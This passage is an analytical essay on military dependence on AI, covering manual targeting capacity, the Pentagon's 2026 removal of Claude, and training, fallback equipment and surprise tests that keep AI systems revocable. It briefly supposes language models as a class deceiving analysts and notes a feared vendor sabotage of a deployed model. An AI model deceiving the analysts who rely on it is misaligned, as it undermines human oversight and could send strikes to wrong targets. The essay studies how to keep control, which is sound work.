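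A smaller cell could still do part of the work. Twenty people working 12-hour days can process 120 targets a day if each target takes two person-hours, or 24 if each takes ten. Both figures are far below the roughly 1,000 targets that Central Command generated on the first day of the Iran campaign, but 24 carefully chosen targets could still matter. The output of manual targeting therefore declines gradually as staff numbers fall. Missile defense can fail completely, because a crew that needs ten seconds to respond but has only four will not intercept anything.

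A military can shorten its target list more easily than it can reduce the amount of incoming data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) argues that satellites, drones and other sensors now collect so much data that automated processing is increasingly hard to avoid. A team analysing images by hand would have to ignore most of them and might miss a launcher that the software would have found. It could still examine known sites, follow up reports from troops and check whatever its commander cared about most.

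In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Much of the time pressure in targeting also comes from the attacker. A ship's crew cannot slow down an incoming missile, but an attacker can usually wait another hour before bombing a warehouse, unless its commanders have promised a thousand strikes a day or believe that the slower side will lose.

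### Whether automation saves people

Maven's hundredfold saving is not typical. Jack Watling, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, argues in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* (War on the Rocks) that automation mostly moves people to other jobs. In June 2022 he traveled with a Ukrainian unit that needed eight people and several vehicles to get one autonomous drone over Russian positions. Besides an operator, the mission needed a technician, a communications specialist and soldiers to protect them. Others planned the route around enemy jamming and studied the images afterwards.

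Watling also considers a 12-soldier infantry squad that receives a small drone and a robot vehicle with a machine gun. Two of its three teams must stay as they are, because the robot cannot storm a trench or handle prisoners. The third team could use the robot's gun, but someone has to watch over the robot, and leaving that person alone on a battlefield is unwise. The drone operator also needs someone nearby. The squad therefore gets no smaller, though it may be much deadlier.

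The US Reaper drone seemed at first to need fewer people than the aircraft it replaced. But it could collect far more images and signals than its crews could use, so the Air Force added analysts, and by the 2010s keeping one Reaper on station could involve up to 150 people. Further automation has since reduced that number. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the early version of Project Maven was worth its cost of about $70 million but was unlikely to pay for itself through lower salaries.

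These cases are consistent with Probasco's finding if automation removes people from one task and adds them to others. The total size of a force is therefore a poor measure of its ability to return to manual work. An army could replace 2,000 targeting staff with 2,000 drone technicians and programmers and lose nearly everyone who could build a target list by hand. The Reaper's image analysts would be more useful in a rollback than the technicians because their work is close to manual targeting, but they are also among the people further automation is most likely to replace.

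Watling observed that military leaders were using robots to explain why falling troop numbers mattered less, at a time when Western armies were struggling to recruit. The technology made an existing shortage easier to accept. In 2026, Richards and Arrington proposed smaller headquarters, arguing that AI can do more of the staff's work, but they did not document any posts being cut. It is unclear how far the Pentagon's staff reductions that year relied on AI having taken over the work. The Brennan Center warns that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested. A convincing case for cutting a post would show that the unit had already managed without it in realistic conditions, and would count the contractors who kept the software running as staff.

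The Pentagon is making Maven more permanent. CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a push to make it a program of record, which normally gives a system its own place in long-term budgets. Planners can then more easily design headquarters around a staff of 20, and the missing 1,980 posts may disappear from the plans.

### What people could still take back

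Speed and scale rule out manual work for fewer tasks than a general claim about modern war might suggest.

| Task | Main limit | What people could do without the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a missile close to a ship | Speed | Almost nothing once it is close |
| Intercepting ballistic missiles | Speed | Little beyond warning people to take cover |
| Shooting at aircraft | Speed in some cases | Identify most targets and approve each shot |
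| Striking mobile launchers | Speed and scale | Hit some before they move |
| Building long target lists | Scale | Build shorter lists, or hire more staff |
| Searching all incoming images | Scale | Search a small share of them |
| Checking fixed targets, crossing oceans, steering ships | Usually neither | Most of the task, with practice |

More practice cannot make people fast enough for the first two tasks, so a commander who distrusts the machine needs a better one or tighter limits on when it may fire. People can still set those limits beforehand and decide when to turn the system on, but they need to understand the system well to do so. Patriot's operators lacked that understanding.

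Mobile launchers are probably the hardest case to classify. A well-staffed manual cell has a fair chance of finding a launcher and getting a strike approved if the launcher stays in place for an hour. But if the enemy learns to fire and leave within five minutes, adding more analysts will not help.

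## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In February 2026 the US government ordered its armed forces to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the Pentagon continued to use it against Iran after the order. Pessimists about military automation expect commanders to keep any system that is helping them win a war. This case is the closest there has been to a test of whether leaders will revoke a useful AI system in wartime, although the dispute began over contract terms, not a mistake by the model.

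Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes." In a statement carried by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon argued that no vendor should restrict the lawful use of a critical capability. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on Claude, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company refused because it thought Claude was too unreliable for such weapons and existing law was unprepared for AI surveillance. Three days before the ban on Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's executives and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He then threatened either to bar the company from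 defense work or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threat to force supply suggests that the department could not easily do without Claude.

### What Claude did

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent acting freely on its own. Claude ran on top of existing software and turned large amounts of raw information into readable summaries. It was not connected to weapons.

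Claude could still influence what other people fired at. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's reporting, reports that Claude helped staff sort satellite images and drone footage and identify possible targets. An analyst who accepted a bad summary might put the wrong building on a target list. Staff also used Claude to search large datasets and write software, Air Force Times reported in March, and some of that software became part of Maven.

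Removing Claude was therefore a smaller step than removing Maven, which had highlighted possible targets before Claude arrived and could continue to do so without it. The Pentagon also controlled the timing of the removal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

### Seven months from order to removal

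| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | The president orders all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but allows the Pentagon six months |
| March 5 or 6 | The Pentagon's chief information officer gives its units 180 days |
| April 2 | A second memo restarts the 180 days |
| May 1 | The Pentagon announces agreements with seven other AI companies |
| May 21 | The Air Force issues its own removal order |
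| August 27 | The original six months run out |
| September 10 | A senior official says about 90 percent of the work has moved |
| September 29 | The revised deadline passes |
| October 5 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

Civilian agencies moved much faster than the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The health department announced it was disabling Claude and told employees to work out what depended on it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had once struggled to remake Fogbank, told its teams to pause any work using Anthropic's AI. No person or other system took over that work, which an agency can tolerate for a while if the work can wait. The comparison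 with the Pentagon isn't quite fair, since the president gave most civilian agencies no phase-out period. But the extra time for the Pentagon suggests that the White House expected the military to have more trouble stopping.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered units to remove Anthropic's products from systems including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. But Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that she reserved the right to grant exemptions for critical missions where "no viable alternative exists." A unit that had become completely dependent on Claude could have cited that dependence in asking to keep it. It is unclear whether any unit did.

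The Pentagon had not yet replaced Claude when the war against Iran began. On March 17, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). That wait alone was about as long as the campaign's first 38 days. In late March the military was still using Claude, mainly through Maven, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

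Davies's second memo moved the deadline from early September to September 29. She used almost the same words as in the first memo but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found that the Air Force took another seven weeks to pass the order on, in a memo of less than a page. The Air Force's research laboratory wrote to contractors on July 9, more than four months after the president's order, asking them to find every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1.

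In early October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC story, puts the delay at about two months, but October 5 is only 39 days after the original deadline and six days after the revised one. The whole process took 220 days, nearly six times as long as the first 38 days of strikes.

### Two accounts of when Claude left Maven

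Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters on September 10 that all Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If Stanley was right in March that the move could not begin for more than a month, Maven probably stopped using Claude between late April and early July.

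Several of the BBC's sources gave a later date than Michael did, saying that staff still used Claude for intelligence work until early October, including for operations against Iran, according to 吳. Michael's statement that Claude was removed "months ago" was supposed to include the platform through which the military had mostly used it in that war.

Both accounts could be true. Michael said that about a tenth of the classified work had not yet moved, and some of that work may have supported the Iran operations from outside Maven. Or Maven's main functions may have moved while some users kept running older tools. Neither account is conclusive, because Michael had an interest in describing a smooth transition and the BBC's sources were anonymous. If the BBC's sources were right, at least some users were still using Claude in a war seven months after the president had banned it.

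### Where the time went

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing Claude with another model was simple, and the magazine put the time needed at minutes. Four other parts of the transition took longer.

One was security approval. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. On May 1 the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies, Reuters' *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms* (2026) reported. Yet in June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, had told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon took much less time than that, probably because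 it treated the work as urgent and because most of the software around the model stayed in place.

Approval of a new Claude model also depends partly on human skill. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people.

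Rebuilding software took time too. Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for the article in Air Force Times. One of them said in March that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Contractors also had to find out whether their software used Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a firm may not know that a program it bought relies on Anthropic.

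Many users also did not want to stop using Claude. In March, some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building new workflows with it, so their dependence was growing even after the order to stop. One contractor said that Claude was the best model available and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael was telling reporters that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He was not a neutral judge, but the rival models had also had six months to improve.

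An official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed the difference on the lack of agents and an email inbox connection in GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform. A better model on the same platform might not have helped much.

Finally, some people had reason to think the ban would not last. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to a rival and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it later. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting on a settlement. Some court rulings also suggested the ban might end. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in late March, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful retaliation. But the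 appeals court in Washington, which was considering a separate designation under another law, refused to suspend it in April and upheld it in September.

The appeals judges issued their April refusal partly because they were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war thus gave the judges a reason not to interfere with Claude's removal, although it also gave the military a reason to delay it. This partly contradicts the pessimists, who expect a war to protect a useful system from removal.

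### How much of the delay was skill loss?

Very little of the reported delay came from people forgetting how to work without Claude. The complaints were about approvals, lost software and inferior replacements. In the clearest example of manual work, an official said that staff were sometimes using Microsoft Excel for tasks they had previously given to Claude, such as searching large datasets. The official called the change wasteful but did not say that anyone had been unable to do the work.

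Even the return to Excel was only a partial rollback, because a spreadsheet still automates sorting and counting. But staff had to decide what to look for and how, which Claude had been doing. No one has published figures on how long the Excel work took or how many errors it contained, so it is unclear whether staff had become worse at this work than they were before 2024, or by how much.

The absence of reported skill loss is weaker evidence than it appears, because the phase-out was designed to keep staff from having to work without AI. Most of them presumably kept Claude until they had a replacement. Researchers detected the Polish doctors' decline only because they had records of colonoscopies done without AI. A targeting cell that switched directly from Claude to ChatGPT would have produced no record of unaided work, so its members could have lost a good deal of skill without anyone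 noticing.

Staff did lose some skill in working with Claude. Heavy users had learned by trial and error which prompts failed and which answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that automation bias might increase for a time after the change, because people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. For example, an analyst who has learned that one model muddles dates but rarely gets place names wrong will keep checking the dates in the next model's summaries, and may miss a wrong place name. Practice in doing the whole task by hand would protect her better than experience with any single model, because she could then judge the summary against the evidence.

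### A new supplier for the same task

The Pentagon revoked a supplier's permission to provide Claude, but almost all the tasks stayed automated. Under the revocation threshold, this counts as substitution, with a few cases of rollback.

The distinction helps explain why the ban came with a delay. In a hypothetical case, if Claude is worth 100, doing the same work in spreadsheets is worth 50, and the changeover cost is 10, removing Claude at once makes sense only if the harm of keeping it exceeds (100 − 50) + 10 = 60. If the Pentagon waits for an approved replacement worth 95, with a changeover cost of 15, that threshold falls to (100 − 95) + 15 = 20. A department that put the harm at 30 would therefore order the removal but wait for the replacement, accepting some harm in the meantime.

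The Pentagon acted much like such a department, although it described a larger danger. In a March 2 memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic might try to disable the model or change its behavior during an operation. If officials had thought this likely, keeping Claude in a war for months would have been reckless. They may have thought it unlikely, or feared losing Claude immediately even more. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the government had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The appeals court considered weighing the risks of new technology to be the secretary's responsibility.

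Automation spread while the Pentagon was removing Claude. GenAI.mil had reached more than 1.3 million users within five months of its launch, according to DW. In September the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Those systems might have served as substitutes if the Pentagon lost confidence in Maven. One official had told staff not to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once. The official wanted people to learn to use AI, but such a rule also gives them fewer chances to practice working without it.

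### Revoked during a war, but not at once

The government ordered Claude's removal during a war and carried it out despite the objections of many users, but it did not switch the system off in the middle of the campaign. It set a six-month limit, extended it by a month and allowed exemptions where there was no alternative. Those who doubted that leaders would revoke a useful system in wartime were right that an immediate withdrawal would be hard to accept, but any who expected the system to survive were wrong.

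Advocates of substitution, who recommend having several suppliers, can claim the most support. Michael himself called relying on a single model a mistake. Once rival models were ready, the Pentagon could do without Claude, and replacing it took months instead of years. The removal barely tested the rebuilding view, because the military did not need to retrain anyone in manual methods.

Substitution worked partly because the problem concerned one company. In court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings its users cannot inspect. Replacing Claude therefore removed any danger that came from Anthropic, but not the danger common to all such models. If the Pentagon had discovered that language models as a class were deceiving analysts, its seven new agreements would have supplied more models with the same fault, and the staff with spreadsheets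 would have mattered far more.

The Pentagon can also end up in the same dispute with a new supplier. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms but then added limits on surveillance after a public and internal backlash. Switching suppliers would not help the Pentagon if they all wanted the same limits.

The conditions for removing Claude were unusually favorable. The model had been on classified networks for little more than a year when the Pentagon ordered its removal, and many of its users had done the same work without it. Several rivals made products that were nearly as good or better. Claude did not control any weapon, and the underlying software stayed in place. The removal still took seven months. If the Pentagon ordered the withdrawal of Maven itself after ten years, few of the staff would ever have worked without it, and no equivalent platform would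 be waiting for approval.

A dangerous fault might, however, get a system removed sooner than a contract dispute did. Staff held on to Claude because they liked it and thought it might return. They would have less reason to delay if it had been directing strikes onto their own side, and officials would have a much better case for waiving the usual approvals. Capital Brief reported that defense technology companies began replacing Claude within days because they did not want to lose their contracts. A stronger motive could therefore have shortened the Pentagon's seven months, and a frightening enough failure would provide one. But the Pentagon also needed time to test models and rebuild software, and that work would be no easier in an emergency.

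## Keeping enough manual skill to make revocation possible

If every AI model shared a fault, the Pentagon would need people who could do the work themselves. Some writers on military training think a force can keep such people if it pays for them before anyone knows whether it will need them. They agree with the pessimists that dependence makes revocation more expensive, but they think a force can avoid much of the added expense.

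### What the practice is worth

In the first example, the revocation threshold was 25 for a well-practiced force and 85 for one that had stopped practicing. A force loses H, the system's expected harm, if it keeps the system, and an amount equal to its own threshold if it withdraws the system. Practice saves the difference between the two forces' losses.

| H | Loss without practice | Loss with practice | Saved by practice |
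|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 (keeps the system) | 20 (keeps the system) | 0 |
| 40 | 40 (keeps it) | 25 (withdraws it) | 15 |
| 65 | 65 (keeps it) | 25 (withdraws it) | 40 |
| 200 | 85 (withdraws it) | 25 (withdraws it) | 60 |

If a fault as bad as the one in the last row occurred once in twenty years, practice would save an average of 60 × 0.05 = 3 units a year, plus whatever it saved on smaller faults. If practice used more units than it saved, the force would do better to accept the risk.

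Practice doesn't help with tasks that people cannot do at all, such as stopping a missile five seconds away, because it does not lower the threshold. A force therefore has to choose which tasks to practice before it decides how much to spend on practice.

### The competence line

Reid calls this choice drawing a "competence line." Commanders sort tasks into those that machines should take over, those that people and machines should do together, and those that soldiers must be able to do without machines. They then train and assess soldiers accordingly. Soldiers can still use software for tasks in the last group on most days, as long as they can also do them without it.

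A task probably belongs in the last group if people can do it, the force cannot leave it undone for long, and the skill would take longer to return than the force could wait. A targeting cell might sort its work like this:

| Task | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting briefing slides | Machine | The work can wait |
| Searching every incoming image | Machine | There are too many images for the staff |
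| Ranking a long target list | People and machine | Software is faster, but the staff know what the commander wants |
| Working out what a building is used for | People alone | A mistake can kill civilians, and the skill is slow to learn |
| Estimating how far a blast will reach | People alone | Every strike needs it, and the steps are easy to forget |

The middle group is the hardest to manage. Reid wants human judgment to act as a safeguard against flawed AI output, but a person who checks a machine's answer needs much of the skill required to produce it. In an example from the Army's doctrine staff, which Stenson describes in *Army Embraces AI to Speed Knowledge to Force*, an AI model wrote a test question from an outdated manual, and the user noticed only because of their expertise on the topic. Putting a task in the middle group may therefore mean adding some of its component skills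 to the last group.

AI agents complicate the sorting further. Reid describes how one agent can retrieve information while a second develops options and a third combines the results. A staff that once did these steps may see only the finished product and get no practice at any of them. Commanders would have to sort each step separately, because a single label for the whole job would hide the skills each step requires.

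Using AI in training can also reinforce incorrect behavior. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, call this "mis-skilling," a term they borrow from medical research. Suppose the software regularly labels a type of farm vehicle as a missile launcher. Recruits who learn from its labels will confidently make the same mistake when they do the task by hand. Their teachers should therefore be people who learned the task without the software, or at least people with images whose contents somebody has confirmed on the ground.

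### Keeping older equipment in service

Skilled people also need equipment on which to use their skills. In *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, Hagerott proposes that the Pentagon slow both the deployment of AI that displaces human skill and the retirement of mature, stand-alone technology. It would also restore selected training in navigation, communication without computers, foreign languages and fighting without a network.

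Hagerott, a former combat systems officer on an Aegis ship, is mainly worried about cyberattack. Hostile code can reach every connected device at once, while a traitor or an impostor in one unit does only local damage. Trained people are also more likely to notice equipment that is failing without warning. As one example of a fallback, he describes the "Get-Home Box" on his old ship, which bypassed the advanced electronics so that sailors could steer and run auxiliary propulsion with basic electrical signals. This was enough to bring the ship back to port, though not to fight a battle.

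He calls people "all but impervious to cyberattack," but this is less true of their work than of their bodies. An analyst who examines a falsified satellite image by hand may miss the falsification, just as the software did. Manual skill protects against corrupted software much better than against corrupted data, unless the analyst has another source to check the data against, such as a report from troops nearby.

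The proposal costs least for equipment that needs little support, such as a sextant, which can be stored for years. The older radio navigation systems that Hagerott would like the sea services to consider reviving need transmitters, spare parts and technicians. He admits that his approach might cost more overall, and that rebuilding the skills to back up many ship systems is impractical. He would accept highly automated systems, and their cyber risk, where speed is critical.

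Hagerott also points to 19th-century navies, which delayed buying fast steamships in favor of more reliable hybrids with both engines and sails. Those navies were right to give up their sails eventually, so the precedent supports keeping the old method only until the new one has proved reliable. A service following this policy would need to decide in advance what counts as proof. Otherwise it will probably get rid of the old equipment the first time its budget is tight.

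### Training with the system switched off

Some military training already works this way. Hagerott notes that Army officer programs still require trainees to navigate on land without GPS or other digital devices. During the Cold War, ship crews practiced with their radios and radars silent so that an enemy could not locate them. The Air Force jammed GPS during its Red Flag exercise in Nevada in 2018, and the unit that plays the enemy at the Army's National Training Center in California jams visiting brigades' radios and GPS.

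These exercises mostly remove a signal. A staff that loses its network may still have a laptop that sorts its data, and a brigade that fights through jamming for two days has not shown that it could plan without AI for a month. An exercise in working without AI would have to remove the models and any tools built on them, but leave the staff their images, maps and telephones. If the network failed too, nobody could tell whether a bad result came from losing the AI or losing the network.

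Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* argues that leaders need training in what to do when AI fails. It compares AI to the M16 rifle, which jammed in firefights after soldiers first received it with little training and no cleaning kits. Soldiers discovered the M16's fault as soon as they fired it, but a staff can use faulty software for months before anyone has reason to try the manual alternative, so the training has to be scheduled.

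Civil aviation has more experience of scheduling manual practice. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when the workload is low. Europe's regulator gave similar advice that year. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals manually and to cope with unreliable airspeed readings.

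The simulator rule applies to every pilot, but whether the advice about ordinary flights is followed depends on each airline and crew. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was in a poor position to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. Without that information, the FAA cannot tell whether its advice has worked.

Pilots can practice hand flying on trips the aircraft would be making anyway, with the autopilot ready if they get into difficulty. A targeting cell could do something similar in peacetime by having its analysts assess one target in every twenty before seeing the software's answer. A cell that handles 200 targets a day would assess ten by hand. At two person-hours each, these would take 20 person-hours a day, or one hour for each member of a 20-person cell.

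The cell would also get an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. Commanders need that figure to estimate H, and few other routine procedures would produce it. Some of the resources spent on practice would therefore count as inspection, which the force ought to be doing already.

### Deactivation without a fallback

The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons (3000.09) adopts the principle that AI systems should be "governable," which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Before a weapon is fielded, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct such behavior. Neither measure requires the military to have people who can do the task while the system is off.

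Hagerott's own service shows the difference. On his ship, he could turn a key that cut the firing signal and stopped the automated defenses. This was an excellent way to deactivate them, but it would not have stopped an incoming missile.

The directive's nearest thing to a fallback rule is a requirement for "operational resilience," which it takes from the Pentagon's cybersecurity policy. A service could read this as including manual methods, but could probably also meet the requirement with a second computer. The directive also applies only to weapon systems, so much of the software that selects and ranks targets for people to approve may fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would extend the rules on testing and deactivation to more of the targeting process, but would not add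 a fallback rule.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the directive to be updated by September 3, 2026, defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." Most of the memorandum's safeguards are meant to keep AI available. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system that troops depend on, and must bring in models from several vendors. A new curriculum will teach staff how to use AI and what its limits are. These measures help agencies substitute one AI system for another, but none of them requires anyone to practice working without AI.

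Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Defense Secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. A manual fallback would address a further risk, that policy still allows human judgment but nobody has practiced using it.

A short rule could suffice. Before fielding a system, its sponsor would have to name the people who would do the task if the Pentagon withdrew the system, and state how long they would need to reach a given standard. For some systems the answer would be "nobody" or "never," but the officials approving the weapon would at least know that. Because the memorandum requires a review of the directive every year, such a rule could be considered without waiting a decade.

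The rule would be harder to enforce than to write. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's existing guidelines. Inspectors would have to check that the named people exist and can do the work.

The Pentagon is also building new organizations around autonomy. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo came two months after the Defense Secretary proposed the command. The command's first officers will presumably have trained elsewhere, and some will know how to do by hand what their machines do. Recording and teaching those methods will be much easier now than after those officers retire.

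### Eight hours for everyone or eighty for a few

Suppose a service is choosing between two plans to preserve manual targeting. One gives 10,000 officers eight hours of practice a year. The other gives 80 hours a year to 200 specialists who have already completed a full course. A working year is about 2,000 hours.

| | 10,000 officers | 200 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a year | 10,000 × 8 = 80,000 | 200 × 80 = 16,000 |
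| Working years | 40 | 8 |
| Breadth | Every headquarters has people who have tried the task | Many headquarters have nobody |
| Depth | Can follow a checklist with help | Can do the whole task and find errors |
| Teaching capacity | Very little | About 2,000 students in three months |

The broad plan takes five times as many training hours and would mainly teach officers that a manual method exists, roughly how long it takes and what it requires. They could assist a specialist and might spot a suspicious answer from the software. But if they forgot at the average rate in the studies of skill retention, they would lose more than half of the accuracy gained in one day's practice before the next. Four two-hour sessions would probably work better for the same number of hours.

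The specialists could start immediately. Working 12-hour days and spending ten person-hours on each target, 200 of them could assess 240 targets a day. That is about a quarter of Central Command's first-day total against Iran, but enough to sustain a slower campaign. In a longer war, they could also teach. If all 200 taught ten students each, they would produce 2,000 analysts in three months, enough to staff the 2003 cell. If only half taught, they could train 1,000 students while the other half assessed 120 targets a day.

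The figure of eight working years leaves out the time needed to train replacement specialists. If specialists served four-year postings, 50 would leave each year, and a 500-hour course for their successors would take another 25,000 hours. The total would then be 41,000 hours, or about 20 working years, not counting the instructors' time. Eight-year postings would halve the course hours, though officers might worry about their careers if they spent that long on a method the service hoped never to use.

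A small group of specialists is also easy to abolish, as the Navy's air gunnery unit was. Ten thousand officers who have tried the task are harder to cut with a single order, and some of them would notice if the specialists disappeared.

A combination looks better than either plan alone. Two hours a year for all 10,000 officers would take 20,000 hours. Adding the 41,000 hours needed for the specialists brings the total to 61,000, which is still less than the broad plan. The officers would learn enough to recognize trouble and use the specialists' help, and the specialists would preserve the skill.

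### Why a force might not pay

Training time is scarce, and practice for unlikely failures is often cut first, as happened with the Navy's daily celestial navigation at sea. Defenders of maintaining manual skills in advance can answer that the competence line shortens the list of skills to preserve, and that checking the software by hand would build some of the practice into the normal working day. These answers help with targeting in peacetime, but the practice would be harder to sustain in a war that kept every analyst busy, and skills would then begin to fade again.

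Critics can also object that token lessons, such as the Naval Academy's three hours on celestial navigation, may be worse than none because they can create false confidence. Suppose the lessons lead a commander to believe that the staff are well practiced and the revocation threshold is 25, when it is really 85. If H is 40, the commander will withdraw the system and lose 85, instead of keeping it and losing 40. The false confidence adds 45 units to the force's losses, on top of the time spent on the lessons.

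This objection is sound against any program that counts hours taught, but it is much weaker against one that measures what people can do, because the commander would discover the mistake through a failed test instead of in a war.

A rival that skips these measures may fight better, because it can spend every training hour on its machines and does not have to maintain two sets of equipment. The size of that advantage depends on which measures it skips. The 10,000 officers work about 20 million hours a year, and the combined plan would take 0.3 percent of that time, which seems too little to decide a war.

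The objection applies most strongly to Hagerott's proposal to slow the deployment of AI. If a new system doubled the number of useful strikes, waiting two years for it could weaken a force far more than any training program would, and an enemy might attack in the meantime. A force could instead keep the training and drop the delay, fielding each system as soon as it passes its tests while experienced personnel continue to practice their manual skills. This would give up some protection, since a fault might appear before the fallback was ready.

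A rival that saves by giving up manual training benefits only while its machines work. A force that can operate by hand, even badly, has an advantage if both sides' software fails. It may also have a reason to attack the enemy's software first, because the enemy can't fall back on manual operation. Nobody can say how likely such a failure is, so this argument supports keeping some manual skill but doesn't show how much.

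### A test without notice

A service could test whether it could revoke an automated system in practice by taking the system away from a unit without warning and measuring how many days the unit needs to reach a stated standard without it. A commander could then compare that figure with the time an enemy is likely to allow.

The service would have to set the standard beforehand, or units would be tempted to count whatever they managed as success. For a targeting cell of 20, the standard might be 24 targets a day for three days in a row, identified at least as accurately as trained analysts usually manage. Accuracy matters because people can stay fast after they have become less accurate. Requiring three days would keep a unit from passing because of one lucky shift or one exhausted expert.

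The examiners would run the test in an exercise, using old images whose contents they already know. They would remove every AI model and every tool built on one, and check that nobody was using a chatbot on a personal phone. To test whether the cell could switch to another model, the service could run a second version that removed only one supplier's model. A cell might pass this second version in an hour but fail the manual one completely. The Pentagon might have had the same result with Claude.

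Tests of manual skill should be unannounced because preparation can hide skill loss. The Essex's Pacific crossing showed what a crew could do after months of training, but a service that has to withdraw a faulty system may have no time to train. Units that expected a test would practice beforehand, so the service should choose both the units and the dates at random.

It would also need to test enough of them. If 30 percent of a service's units would fail, five units chosen at random would all pass about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). With ten units, the chance falls to about 3 percent. A service with several dozen targeting cells could therefore learn a lot from ten surprise tests a year.

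Examiners should continue testing after a bad first day, because units that recover need different help from units that don't. A unit that starts at 20 percent of the standard and recovers in four days is probably out of practice, while one that starts at 60 percent and never improves may lack people, data or anyone who ever learned the task. If the force can wait a week, only the first unit has a usable fallback.

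Senior officers may resist a test that could embarrass them, and might be tempted to exempt the units that depend most on AI on the grounds that they are too busy. Those units' results matter most. If a cell cannot spare a week in peacetime to work without its software, that is evidence that the service would struggle to withdraw the software in a war.
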